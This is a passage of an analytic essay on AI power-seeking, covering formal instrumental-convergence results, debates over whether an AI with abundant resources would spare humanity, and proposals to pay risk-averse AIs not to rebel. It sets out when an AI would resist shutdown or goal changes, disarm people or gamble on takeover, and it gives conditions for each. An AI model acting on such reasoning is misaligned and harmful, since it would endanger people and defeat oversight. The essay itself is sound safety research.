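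The theory uses finiteness in at least three places. Having finitely many states and actions guarantees that a best plan exists, and bounded rewards guarantee that the average in the definition exists. A finite set of states can also be relabelled in only finitely many ways, so one can count the relabellings.

The counting argument is the least robust of these. If two states each lead to infinitely many others, each set of options can contain a relabelled copy of the other, just as the whole numbers can be paired off with the even numbers. Neither state then has "more" options in the sense used in the theorem. The comparison with shutdown is more robust, because if there are infinitely many alternatives to "off" and the rewards are random as before, then with probability 1 some alternative is better than "off".

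Gaining options without giving anything up cannot lower the best value an agent can attain, and this basic inequality does not depend on anything being finite. But if that value is infinite with or without the extra options, the agent has no reason to prefer having them.

Turner and colleagues caution that their results concern optimal behaviour in environments that the agent can fully observe, and that real systems are rarely optimal. More power is also not always worth having. In one of their examples, one route gives access to three resting places and another to only two, but the second is the better choice two times out of three because the first is usually a detour. Turner has also added a warning to his own site's copy of a later post by Stavrianos, a collaborator, saying that he now considers it a mistake to think of rewards as incentives that a trained system pursues. In his view,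 rewards shape the system during training, and the goals it ends up with are a separate matter.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a model without rewards or discounting in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes, which it may rank in any way. Because there are finitely many outcomes, utility has a maximum and a minimum, and Tarsney scales it to run from 0 to 1.

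A *lottery* assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power in a given situation when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries. Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways and, for each, asks what an agent with a random utility function would choose. The utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and has zero probability of making every outcome equally good.

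| Relation | Situation A gives more power than B if | Between A and B, a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and others | is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A |
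| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

Proposition 1 covers the case where A includes every lottery available in B. An agent's favourite lottery in B is also available in A, so A is never worse. For any lottery that only A offers, some utility function ranks it above everything in B. Small changes to that utility function don't alter the ranking, so a random agent has a positive chance of strictly preferring A.

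Finiteness matters only in the second half of this proof. It ensures that B has a best lottery and that a flat boundary separates B's lotteries from the extra one, which is how Tarsney finds the utility function he needs. It also makes clear what it means for the distribution to rule out no utility function. The first half, which shows that A is never worse, holds without finiteness.

Proposition 2 covers interiority and is much stronger. Since A extends in every direction beyond the agent's favourite lottery in B, the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and still have a lottery that A offers. So every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers A to B. The proof again relies on B having a best lottery, which an infinite set may lack. The agent can still improve on each lottery in B, but if the values in B have no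 upper bound, neither do those in A, and the strict advantage disappears.

Survival fits these definitions well. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so the only lottery left is whatever will happen without it. An agent that survives can usually get that lottery by doing nothing, and it can get others as well. So survival is better by inclusion, and typically by interiority. Free information works similarly, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

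However, real choices usually close off some options while opening others, so inclusion and interiority seldom apply exactly. Proposition 5 rules out a general remedy by showing that no ranking of *all* situations by power correctly predicts which of two situations a random agent is more likely to choose.

To prove this, Tarsney compares two offers to an agent facing ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent eliminate one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one values the first offer at 1 and the second at 0.92. An agent that is happy with only one outcome values them at 0.11 and 0.25. Which offer gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. This would still be true if there were infinitely many outcomes, because the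 agent could get the same two offers about ten of them.

The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser prefers any other situation to it, and most would take some risk to get it unless their prospects were already very good. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

An AI that could do whatever it wanted, without limits of any kind, would already have absolute power. No other situation could add to the lotteries available to it, and shutdown would reduce its options to one. But unlimited *resources* don't give an AI absolute power. Even with infinite metal and energy, it might be unable to guarantee that nobody will switch it off.

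### Conflict when nobody is short of anything

Tarsney notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, and each would go along with any other suggestion, then each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can be sure of getting an outcome only if no other agent can prevent it.

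In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos proves a precise version of this for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. A player's power is the highest average reward that player could get, given how the others play. The players' powers add up to at least the constant total, and they equal it if and only if everyone is responding to the others as well as possible. In chess, a win can be scored as 1 and a loss as −1. If two beginners both play so badly that perfect play would beat either of them, each has a power of 1, and the sum is 2. If both play as well as possible, the sum falls to 0, so power has become scarcer even though there are as many chess pieces as before.

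If resources were plentiful, people and an AI could both have most of what they want, so they would not be playing a constant-sum game overall. Control of the off switch is closer to a constant-sum game, because people either can or can't switch the AI off against its will.

People might also change an AI's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia will later choose between $a$ and $b$. If she changes her desires now, she will certainly choose $a$. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever she now prefers. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two results, while changing them gives her a third, which is $a$ with altered desires. If the strength of her desire for each of the three results is drawn independently from the same distribution, she prefers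 to keep her desires two times out of three. With ten things to choose from later, she prefers to keep them ten times out of eleven. So having more options gives her more reason to protect her goals.

People could also threaten an AI by building a rival with different goals. If resources are scarce, the rival might use up materials that the first AI needs. Even if resources are unlimited, the rival could still destroy or reprogram the first AI, and it might have unlimited resources for doing so.

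Whether these threats give an AI reason to disarm people depends on the odds. Let $V$ be the value to the AI of staying on, with shutdown counting as zero. Let $q$ be the probability that people shut it down if it leaves them alone, and $f$ the probability that it gets shut down anyway if it tries to disarm them. Let $c$ be whatever the attempt costs it in either case, including any concern it has for people. The AI gains by trying only if

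$$(q - f)\,V > c.$$

Abundance can increase $V$, but if trying is riskier than waiting, no value of $V$ makes trying worthwhile. If waiting is riskier, a larger $V$ makes the gain more likely to exceed $c$. For an agent whose utility cannot exceed 1, with $q = 0.05$ and $f = 0.04$, the gain is at most 0.01, and a fairly weak concern for people would outweigh it. With unbounded utility, $V$ could be large enough for the gain to outweigh almost any concern.

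Abundance also affects $q$. An AI with plenty of resources could keep thousands of copies of itself, or move somewhere people can't reach, and would then have little reason to attack anyone. People would keep their food and homes, but they could no longer correct the AI, or stop it if it later did something terrible.

Experiments by Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, suggest that one agent can gain power at another's expense even when their goals aren't opposed. Two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, moved around a maze of 31 cells. Their goals were statistically unrelated, they could share a cell, and neither could block the other. Even so, the human agent had less power when the AI stood at a junction, where the AI had more ways to go. Across all 961 pairs of positions, the more power one agent had, the less the other tended to have.

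This apparent conflict without scarcity depends on how Harris defined the goals. Every reward depends on both agents' positions. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, neither could have affected the other.

Harris then added a rule that the agents couldn't share a cell. This reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better by keeping apart, but worsened it between far-sighted agents, because the AI had the most power where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris presents these findings as examples of what can happen, not as a systematic survey.

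Some goals bring an AI into direct conflict with people. One of Gallow's examples is an AI that wants to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Matter from other galaxies can't substitute for the Earth. An AI that wants everyone now alive to hold a certain belief can't satisfy that goal by creating new people who hold it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of regions, such goals give the AI reason to alter the region where people live as an end in itself, even if resources are unlimited.

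Goals about relative position can also give an AI a reason to seek power without scarcity. Suppose an AI wants to control the largest possible share of all resources in use, and it has 90 units while people have 10. Doubling everyone's resources leaves its share at 90%. More resources raise its share only if people's resources grow by a smaller proportion, so it has a reason to limit their growth even when neither side lacks anything.

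No theorem establishes how common such goals would be. But AI systems built to do things for people will probably have them more often than agents with random goals, because many useful tasks concern particular people, their property or their planet.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Gallow accepts that Sia will tend to make choices that allow for more choices later, but doubts that this gives her a reason to get rid of humanity. People might shut her down, which would end her choices, but other agents also keep presenting her with decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer. Gallow also finds that Sia is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance, and an attempt to exterminate humanity could leave a lot to chance because its result depends on how people respond.

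Abundance makes each added or lost option matter less. If Sia already has a million options, the ones that people add or remove make almost no difference to her average prospects, unless people offer something she can't get elsewhere. The danger that they will shut her down or change her goals remains, and she has to weigh it against the danger of fighting them.

In an example of Gallow's, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans takes the safe option immediately, so if her desires are random and she sticks to the plan that best satisfies them, she will probably pull the trigger. A bias towards choices that *may* lead to more choices therefore isn't a bias towards staying alive. The example depends on the safe option leading to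 no further choices. An agent with plentiful resources would normally have many safe options that led to further choices, so a smaller share of its plans would begin with Russian roulette.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the case for AI risk needs the strongest of his three claims, that agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit"). Turner and colleagues show at most that many agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this helps explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try.

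Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands when, or whether, seeking power in their sense disempowers other agents. Abundance strengthens Thorstad's objection because an agent that already has all the resources it can use doesn't need more. Thorstad grants that the argument would succeed if agents saw disempowering humanity as *necessary* to prevent shutdown. This is also less plausible if agents can easily protect themselves with distance and backups, but it remains possible if people have the same resources and can pursue the agents.

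He also objects to predicting what agents will do by counting states. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states to rest in and the rest of the world has ten, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland for 1,000 of every 1,010 ways of assigning rewards. The argument that most agents would avoid shutdown therefore also implies that most agents would enter Dreamland. If they would, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because any sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, the number of states is poor evidence about what an agent will do.

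Counting becomes even less reliable when resources are abundant. Plentiful computing power would make it easy to build an enormous Dreamland, but it would also multiply the possible states outside it, so the result would depend on how finely the modeller divided the inside and the outside into states. If both had infinitely many states, counting would give no answer.

Tarsney's inclusion relation avoids this problem because it compares the lotteries without relabelling them. An agent that stays outside Dreamland while the door is open can still go in later, so it loses nothing by waiting except the delay. The same is true of an agent that can switch itself off at any time.

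Thorstad's last objection is that reassigning an agent's rewards tells us little about that agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would prefer robbery, but that doesn't affect what Thorstad does, and he could not easily have ended up with those values. If blackmail and murder are also possible, far more of the reassignments favour crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. The objection also undermines any argument that abundance makes AI systems more dangerous by giving them more options. In the earlier example, adding alternatives reduced the share of assignments that favoured shutdown from one in three to one in 1,001, but it did not change any actual AI's goals.

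How widely the objection applies depends on how AI systems acquire their goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and his result about interiority doesn't require them to be. It applies to any expected-utility maximiser that cares about outcomes at all, unless the agent also intrinsically dislikes seeking power. The result therefore covers benevolent agents as much as harmful ones, and Thorstad points out that an agent can seek power in this sense to save the whales.

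## Would an AI in a very large universe leave Earth alone?

If matter and energy are plentiful elsewhere, an AI might simply go and get them there. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argued that people have nothing to fear from AI for roughly this reason. In premises, the argument is:

1. Humans can live only in "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet".
2. AI systems can live in space, so the whole universe is open to them.
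3. An AI with the whole universe to expand into has no reason to fight people for one planet.
4. So AI systems will leave the Earth and never look back.

Tipler also expects AI systems to be peaceful because science depends on the free exchange of ideas, but this argument does not depend on the size of the universe.

The weak step is from 2 to 3. Tipler compares AI systems leaving Earth to early humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. But millions of people live in the Rift Valley today and use its land and water, even though other people have settled the rest of the world. Software can also be copied, so an AI can expand into space without leaving Earth. Tipler thinks that AI systems might take the Moon or Mars apart, and he doesn't explain why they wouldn't do the same to Earth.

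### More energy elsewhere is not enough

In their reply to Tipler, Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that space may be a better place to run and cool computers, and that solar panels may work better in the asteroid belt. But their theorems imply that an AI that is indifferent to people will strip the Earth as well if the extra resources are at all useful to it. Anyone who expects such an AI to leave people alone therefore has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources.

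They find this implausible. Each square metre of land receives around $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on an average square metre hold around $10^8$ joules of chemical energy. People have extracted a surplus from these sources with fairly simple tools, and a superintelligent machine should do better.

How much this energy matters depends on how much the AI can already collect. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so the living things on it hold about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ joules, or roughly 25 years of the world's present energy use. That would be a lot for an AI that still runs on human power stations. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would receive the same amount every 40 microseconds. It might still gain energy on balance by burning the forests, but so little that almost any reason not to would outweigh the gain.

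Sparing the forests wouldn't save anyone if the collectors blocked the sunlight, though.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky's reply to the abundance argument, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), concerns an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a set of collectors that captures nearly all of the Sun's light. To keep people alive, the AI would have to leave a hole in the shell. The Earth is a disc of radius $r$, about 6,400 km, as seen from the Sun, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius $d$, about 150 million km. So the hole would cost the AI

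$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{r^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

of its income. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will hand it over. If the AI has no interest in what lives on Earth, a hole that points at the Earth is just a slightly smaller income.

Several readers pointed out that Arnault gives money to charity. Yudkowsky replied that the analogy is meant to be narrow. Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and there are far more possible ways to spend $77 than he has money for, so we can infer very little from his wealth about whether he will pay for any particular one.

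Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did want to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In his view, if people survive, it will be because the AI cares about them, and the size of the solar system will hardly matter. This goes too far, because an AI that cared only a little might give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive but not a tenth, and the share it has to give up depends on how much it has in total.

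People might instead try to pay for the sunlight. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 of each for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

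The law assumes that Sylvania will go on existing. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could save two by seizing the land and farming it itself, it would do better to seize it. Yudkowsky's example is horses, which could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. For trade to save people, they would have to turn their sunlight into something the AI values more than what it could make from the same sunlight. He thinks it would be odd if they could.

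He is probably right about an AI that can already build anything people can build. Before that, people would have more to sell, because they run the mines, factories and power stations that the AI needs. A ruler who expects to tax people for many years has a reason to keep them productive, and an AI in control of the world's economy might too. That reason disappears once machines can do the work for less than it costs to keep people alive.

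### What waiting costs

An AI that wanted to spare people would give up more by slowing down than by leaving Earth its sunlight. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates appear in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), points out that rapid industrial growth could boil the oceans or use up the biosphere, so the AI would have to wait while it built shelters and moved people into them. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping the Earth itself in good condition and doing more of the building in space might take up to three years longer, though probably less than one.

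Delay would reduce the number of galaxies an AI could ever reach, because the reachable universe is shrinking. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 95% of the galaxies we can see today are already too far away for anything leaving Earth to reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. The part still within reach contains about 20 billion galaxies, with at least $10^{21}$ stars.

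The rate of loss follows from a short calculation. Light that leaves the Earth today can eventually arrive at places that are now up to about 16 billion light-years away. Light that leaves a year later falls short by about one light-year, measured on today's scale. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about

$$\frac{3 \times 1}{16 \times 10^9} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-10},$$

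or one part in five billion. That is about four galaxies a year. Probes slower than light reach a smaller sphere, but they lose roughly the same share of it each year.

The table compares these delays with the sunlight an AI would give up by leaving Earth alone. It treats the Sun as an average star, and the last column multiplies each share by Arnault's $170 billion.

| What the AI gives up | Stars lost | Share of the reachable universe | Share of $170 billion |
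|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, permanently | less than a billionth of one | $5 \times 10^{-31}$ | far less than a cent |
| One month | 16 billion | $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2.70 |
| One year | 190 billion | $1.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $32 |
| Three years | 560 billion | $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | $96 |

So for an AI that can expand beyond the solar system, Yudkowsky's $77 greatly overstates what it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight, but is about right for what it would lose from a delay of two or three years. The calculation also supports Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach.

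It matters that the delay comes at the start. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that a civilisation could take Mercury apart, build solar collectors from it, and then launch probes towards every reachable galaxy with about six hours of the Sun's output. The launch is quick compared with the decades needed to build the industry, so a month lost in that early period sets back the whole expansion by a month.

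### Would a slight concern for people be enough?

If sparing people takes so few resources, the AI needs only a very slight reason to do it. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and would collectively give up much more than a millionth of their resources to protect them if that were enough. Humans are the only example we have of minds this intelligent. He thought it would be surprising if we could be confident that AI systems would care less than a millionth as much as humans do.

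Christiano argues that an AI might be slightly kind even if nobody succeeds in giving it good values. If its preferences are a jumble of many parts, as human preferences are, there are many chances for one of them to be kind. Evolution and training would also do little to remove a kindness so slight that it barely affects the mind's behavior. AI systems also learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and they do well in training if they treat people well. The counterargument Christiano took most seriously is that evolution shaped humans while they weren't very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were a handicap in training, enough training would eventually remove it.

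Soares doubted that even humans are kind in the way the argument requires. If we met a young alien species, he suspected, we would be more interested in teaching the aliens the meaning of friendship than in giving them what they wanted. He also argued that an AI might not leave Earth alone even if doing so took few resources, because it may slightly prefer another use for them. Christiano replied that someone who is trying to help a creature, and sees that it hates the help, will usually try something else. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people around and reshape them to its own taste, rather than kill them.

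Yudkowsky and Soares reopened the dispute with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They think even this would probably turn out badly. The AI might grant any wish, so that humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. The AI's other preferences would also interfere. People who want to preserve nature would still get rid of some parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things too.

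An AI could have all the resources it needed to keep people alive and use them for something people would hate, so this objection applies however few resources sparing people would take. In the Bit Universe, likewise, an agent with free energy and a slight concern for the people's region rearranges it to suit itself. But a concern for leaving people alone is harder to distort than a concern for giving them a wonderful future, because the AI would mainly need to care whether they object, rather than know a great deal about what is good for them. The supplement's examples therefore count strongly against expecting a wonderful future, but less strongly against expecting people to survive.

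Another objection from Greenblatt's critics is that he moves too quickly from an AI caring slightly about people to its giving up a small share of its resources for them. A month's delay would put only a tiny share of the reachable universe out of the AI's reach, but that share contains 16 billion stars. Suppose an AI values humanity's survival as much as a million stars, and values each additional star as much as the last. It would give up almost a million stars to save people, but it wouldn't wait a month, because it would lose far more than that.

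An AI could therefore care slightly about people in two ways. An AI with *proportional* concern is willing to spend a fixed share of its resources on people, however many resources it has. An AI with *absolute* concern values people as much as some fixed number of stars. If the radius of the reachable universe doubled, its surface would be four times as large and its volume eight times as large. A month's delay would then lose the AI four times as many stars, but half as large a share of the total. So a larger universe makes people safer from an AI with proportional concern, but puts them in more danger from an AI with absolute concern and an unbounded desire for stars.

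An absolute concern for people is enough if the AI's utility levels off as it gains stars. With the bounded utility function $x/(x+k)$, an agent that already has a very large number of stars $M$ and gives up a much smaller number $N$ loses about $kN/M^2$ units of utility. Doubling the radius multiplies $N$ by 4 and $M^2$ by 64, so the loss falls to a sixteenth. Such an AI therefore loses less by sparing people in a larger universe, both in absolute terms and as a share of its total utility.

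Greenblatt answers that he means the proportional kind, which he says people often have. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. This seems true of people but may not be of AI systems.

An AI could also spare people because someone else would give it something in return. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt suggests that the AI might expect to meet aliens who care about humanity and would trade with the AI to keep people alive. He also includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. In the discussion below the notes, he guesses that trade accounts for about 60% of his hope that AI systems will have a slight reason to spare people, and kindness for about 40%. One reader who accepted the outline of the argument put the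 chance of any such reason at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader thought few aliens would want these particular people alive when they could have a trillion other happy beings instead. The trade would also not have to be for living people, since an AI could scan their brains, store the scans and kill them.

Greenblatt's estimates, which he calls low-effort, assume that misaligned AI systems have already taken over. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these imply a roughly 70% chance that the systems have such a motive and that it is enough. After also allowing for stronger motives, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone.

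He puts the overall chance of extinction after a takeover higher, at about 25%, and expects about half of all people to die. Much of the difference comes from deaths during the takeover itself, when AI systems might kill people to win or to stop them from fighting back. An AI's willingness to give up a billionth of the universe doesn't protect people much at that stage, because by sparing them it would risk losing all of it. So an AI that would have left people the Earth afterwards might still kill them in the conflict over threats and shutdown.

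### Can the supply be unlimited?

These estimates assume that the reachable universe is finite. Space may be infinite, but as long as its expansion keeps accelerating, an agent that starts from Earth can reach only a finite part of it.

In 1979, before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite supply of energy might be enough to think forever. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit is proportional to its temperature, so each thought can use less energy as the universe cools. If the first million thoughts use one unit of energy, the next million half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds two units, even though the thoughts never end. Getting rid of waste heat becomes slower in the cold, so Dyson proposed hibernating for longer and longer periods while the heat radiated away.

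If this worked, an agent with finite resources could do an unlimited amount of thinking, provided it was willing to wait a very long time.

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that a computer can't go on having new thoughts forever in a universe like ours. A computer with a finite memory must eventually erase something or repeat itself, and erasing a bit takes energy. The colder the computer, the less energy it needs, but accelerating expansion keeps the temperature of the universe from falling below around $10^{-30}$ degrees above absolute zero, because the horizon beyond which nothing can reach us gives off a very faint heat. No computer can cool itself below that temperature without using energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only finitely many erasures. At that temperature, a kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy would be enough for more than $10^{69}$ of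 them.

According to current physics, the real universe contains a vast but finite stock of resources. As the universe cools, a patient AI has a reason to delay using its energy, since a joule will power about $10^{30}$ times as many bit erasures in the far future as it does at today's background temperature. But the AI has no reason to delay collecting energy, because distant galaxies keep moving out of reach and stars keep burning their fuel.

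### What an infinite stock leaves scarce

Suppose present physics is wrong, and an AI could go on reaching new stars forever. If it expanded at the speed of light through evenly spaced stars, a one-year delay at the start would leave it with 3% fewer stars after a century and 0.3% fewer after a thousand years. The percentage shrinks towards zero, but the number of missing stars keeps growing. In the long run, the delay would hardly matter to an AI with proportional concern, but it would matter more and more to an AI with absolute concern.

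An impatient AI would lose much more. Suppose it discounts the future by 1% a year, and values each new star according to when it gets there. The number of new stars grows with the square of the time $t$ since it set out, so the stars it reaches in year $t$ are worth

$$t^2 e^{-0.01t},$$

which is highest after 200 years and falls almost to nothing within a few thousand. The infinite stock is worth only a finite amount to this AI, and nearly all of the value lies close to home. A one-year delay costs it 1% of everything it will ever have, which is about fifty million times the share that a patient AI would lose to the expansion of space. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons why a slight concern might fail to save people. He adds that an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover, since a takeover takes time, and would be readier to make a deal with people instead.

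Suppose an AI's industry doubles in size every six months. If it starts with twice as much material and energy, it reaches every later stage six months sooner, and if it starts with 10% more, about 25 days sooner. At the very beginning, the power stations, metals and factories that people use are most of what the AI could start with, so taking them could save it months or years. Once it has taken Mercury apart, taking them would save it almost no time. People are therefore most exposed early on, when the AI can make the least use of the rest of the universe. But that is also when it has the most to gain from their work, and Greenblatt notes that it might avoid killing people for a while to keep human allies.

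Competition can make time scarce even when resources are plentiful. Suppose two AI systems of equal size both double every six months, and one pauses for a month to move people into shelters. It would then stay about 11% smaller than its rival, and its share of their combined industry would fall from 50% to 47%. If they divide whatever they reach in proportion to their industry, it loses 3% of the total by pausing. Without a rival, it would lose less than a ten-billionth. If both paused for the same month, neither would fall behind, but each would have to trust the other to pause.

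## AI systems whose goals can be satisfied

A month's delay or the loss of a few galaxies matters only to an AI that still wants more resources. An AI that needed only modest resources to satisfy its goal would have little reason to compete for more, and people might be able to give it what it wanted. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested building such systems as a fallback in case reliably safe AI proves infeasible.

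Shulman was concerned with AI systems that could threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of winning. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less dangerous in such systems, because a lower chance of success makes an AI less likely to win a conflict and also less inclined to start one. The AI has to weigh what it gets by cooperating against what it would get from an attack that succeeded and from one that failed. Call these utilities $C$, $W$ and $F$, and let $p$ be the chance that an attack succeeds. The AI attacks if

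$$pW + (1-p)F > C, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{C-F}{W-F}.$$

If an AI's goals take few resources to satisfy, $C$ is close to $W$ and the AI has to be almost certain of winning before it attacks. Shulman also suggested that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between $C$ and $W$, for example by promising a cooperative AI a share of what it wants.

### A gamble on everything

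Suppose there is one unit of resources in total. An AI can keep 0.1 for certain, or gamble on getting the whole unit with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. If having nothing is worth zero, the AI gambles when $p$ exceeds $u(0.1)/u(1)$.

With the unbounded utility function $u(x) = x$, this threshold is 0.1. With the bounded function $u(x) = x/(x+0.01)$, keeping 0.1 is worth 0.909 and having everything is worth 0.990, so the AI gambles only if $p$ exceeds about 0.92. With the satiable function $u(x) = \min(x/0.1,\,1)$, keeping 0.1 already gives the AI the maximum utility of 1, so it has nothing to gain by gambling.

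The next table shows how the threshold changes as the total grows while people's offer stays at 0.1. It adds a fourth function, $\sqrt{x}$, which has diminishing returns but no ceiling.

| Total resources | $x$ | $\sqrt{x}$ | $x/(x+0.01)$ | $\min(x/0.1,\,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.918 | never |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.910 | never |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.909 | never |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 | 0.909 | never |

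Abundance therefore makes the unbounded agents more dangerous. With a million units to win, the agent in the first column would risk everything it has on a one-in-five-million chance. Diminishing returns only slow this effect, because for any unbounded utility function $W$ grows without limit while $C$ stays fixed, so the threshold falls towards zero. The bounded agent's threshold can't fall below 0.909, because 0.1 units already give it 90.9% of its maximum possible utility.

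The result is different if people share the abundance. If the AI can always keep a tenth of the total, the unbounded agent's threshold stays at 0.1 however large the total becomes. The bounded agent's threshold rises with the total, from 0.991 at a total of 10 to 0.9999 at a total of 1,000.

In this example, an AI whose utility has a ceiling is safe only if an amount that people can spare gets it most of the way to that ceiling. The function $x/(x+10)$ also has a ceiling, but 0.1 units get the agent only 1% of the way there. Its threshold starts at 0.109, close to the linear agent's, and falls to 0.0099 as the total grows.

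Even the satiable agent may attack if people offer it too little or if it doubts they will keep their word. If they offer it 0.05, it is half satisfied and will attack if its chance of winning is above 50%. If they offer it nothing, it will attack if it has any chance of winning. If they offer enough to satisfy it fully, but it thinks there is only a 60% chance they will keep their word, cooperating is worth 0.6 to it, and it will attack if its chance of winning is above 60%. The same doubt lowers the bounded agent's threshold from 92% to 55%.

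### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, builds on this idea. It proposes that AI companies train their systems so that resources have steeply diminishing value for them, whatever their final goals turn out to be. The companies would then pay the systems for their work, which would give a misaligned AI something to lose.

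Such a deal would hardly be possible with a linear AI. If a paperclip maker thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill observe that people wouldn't want to give up so much, that an AI with half the universe would be well placed to seize the rest, and that the AI might not believe the offer.

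They recommend a bounded utility function with "constant absolute risk aversion", or CARA:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}.$$

Here $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. In their main example $\alpha$ is 0.01, the AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. A payment of $x$ dollars is enough if

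$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which comes to about \$394. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, people could pay this as a wage of 10 cents a day. The size of the universe doesn't appear in the calculation, because no prize can be worth more than 1 to this AI.

More generally, if the AI expects people to pay with probability $q$ and expects a rebellion to succeed with probability $p$, the payment has to exceed

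$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{q}{q-p}.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, \$12 is enough. As $p$ approaches $q$, the price rises without limit, and beyond that point no payment works. So the proposal can't restrain an AI that thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this. They want people to pay weaker AIs, before such systems exist, to reveal any misalignment and help with safety research.

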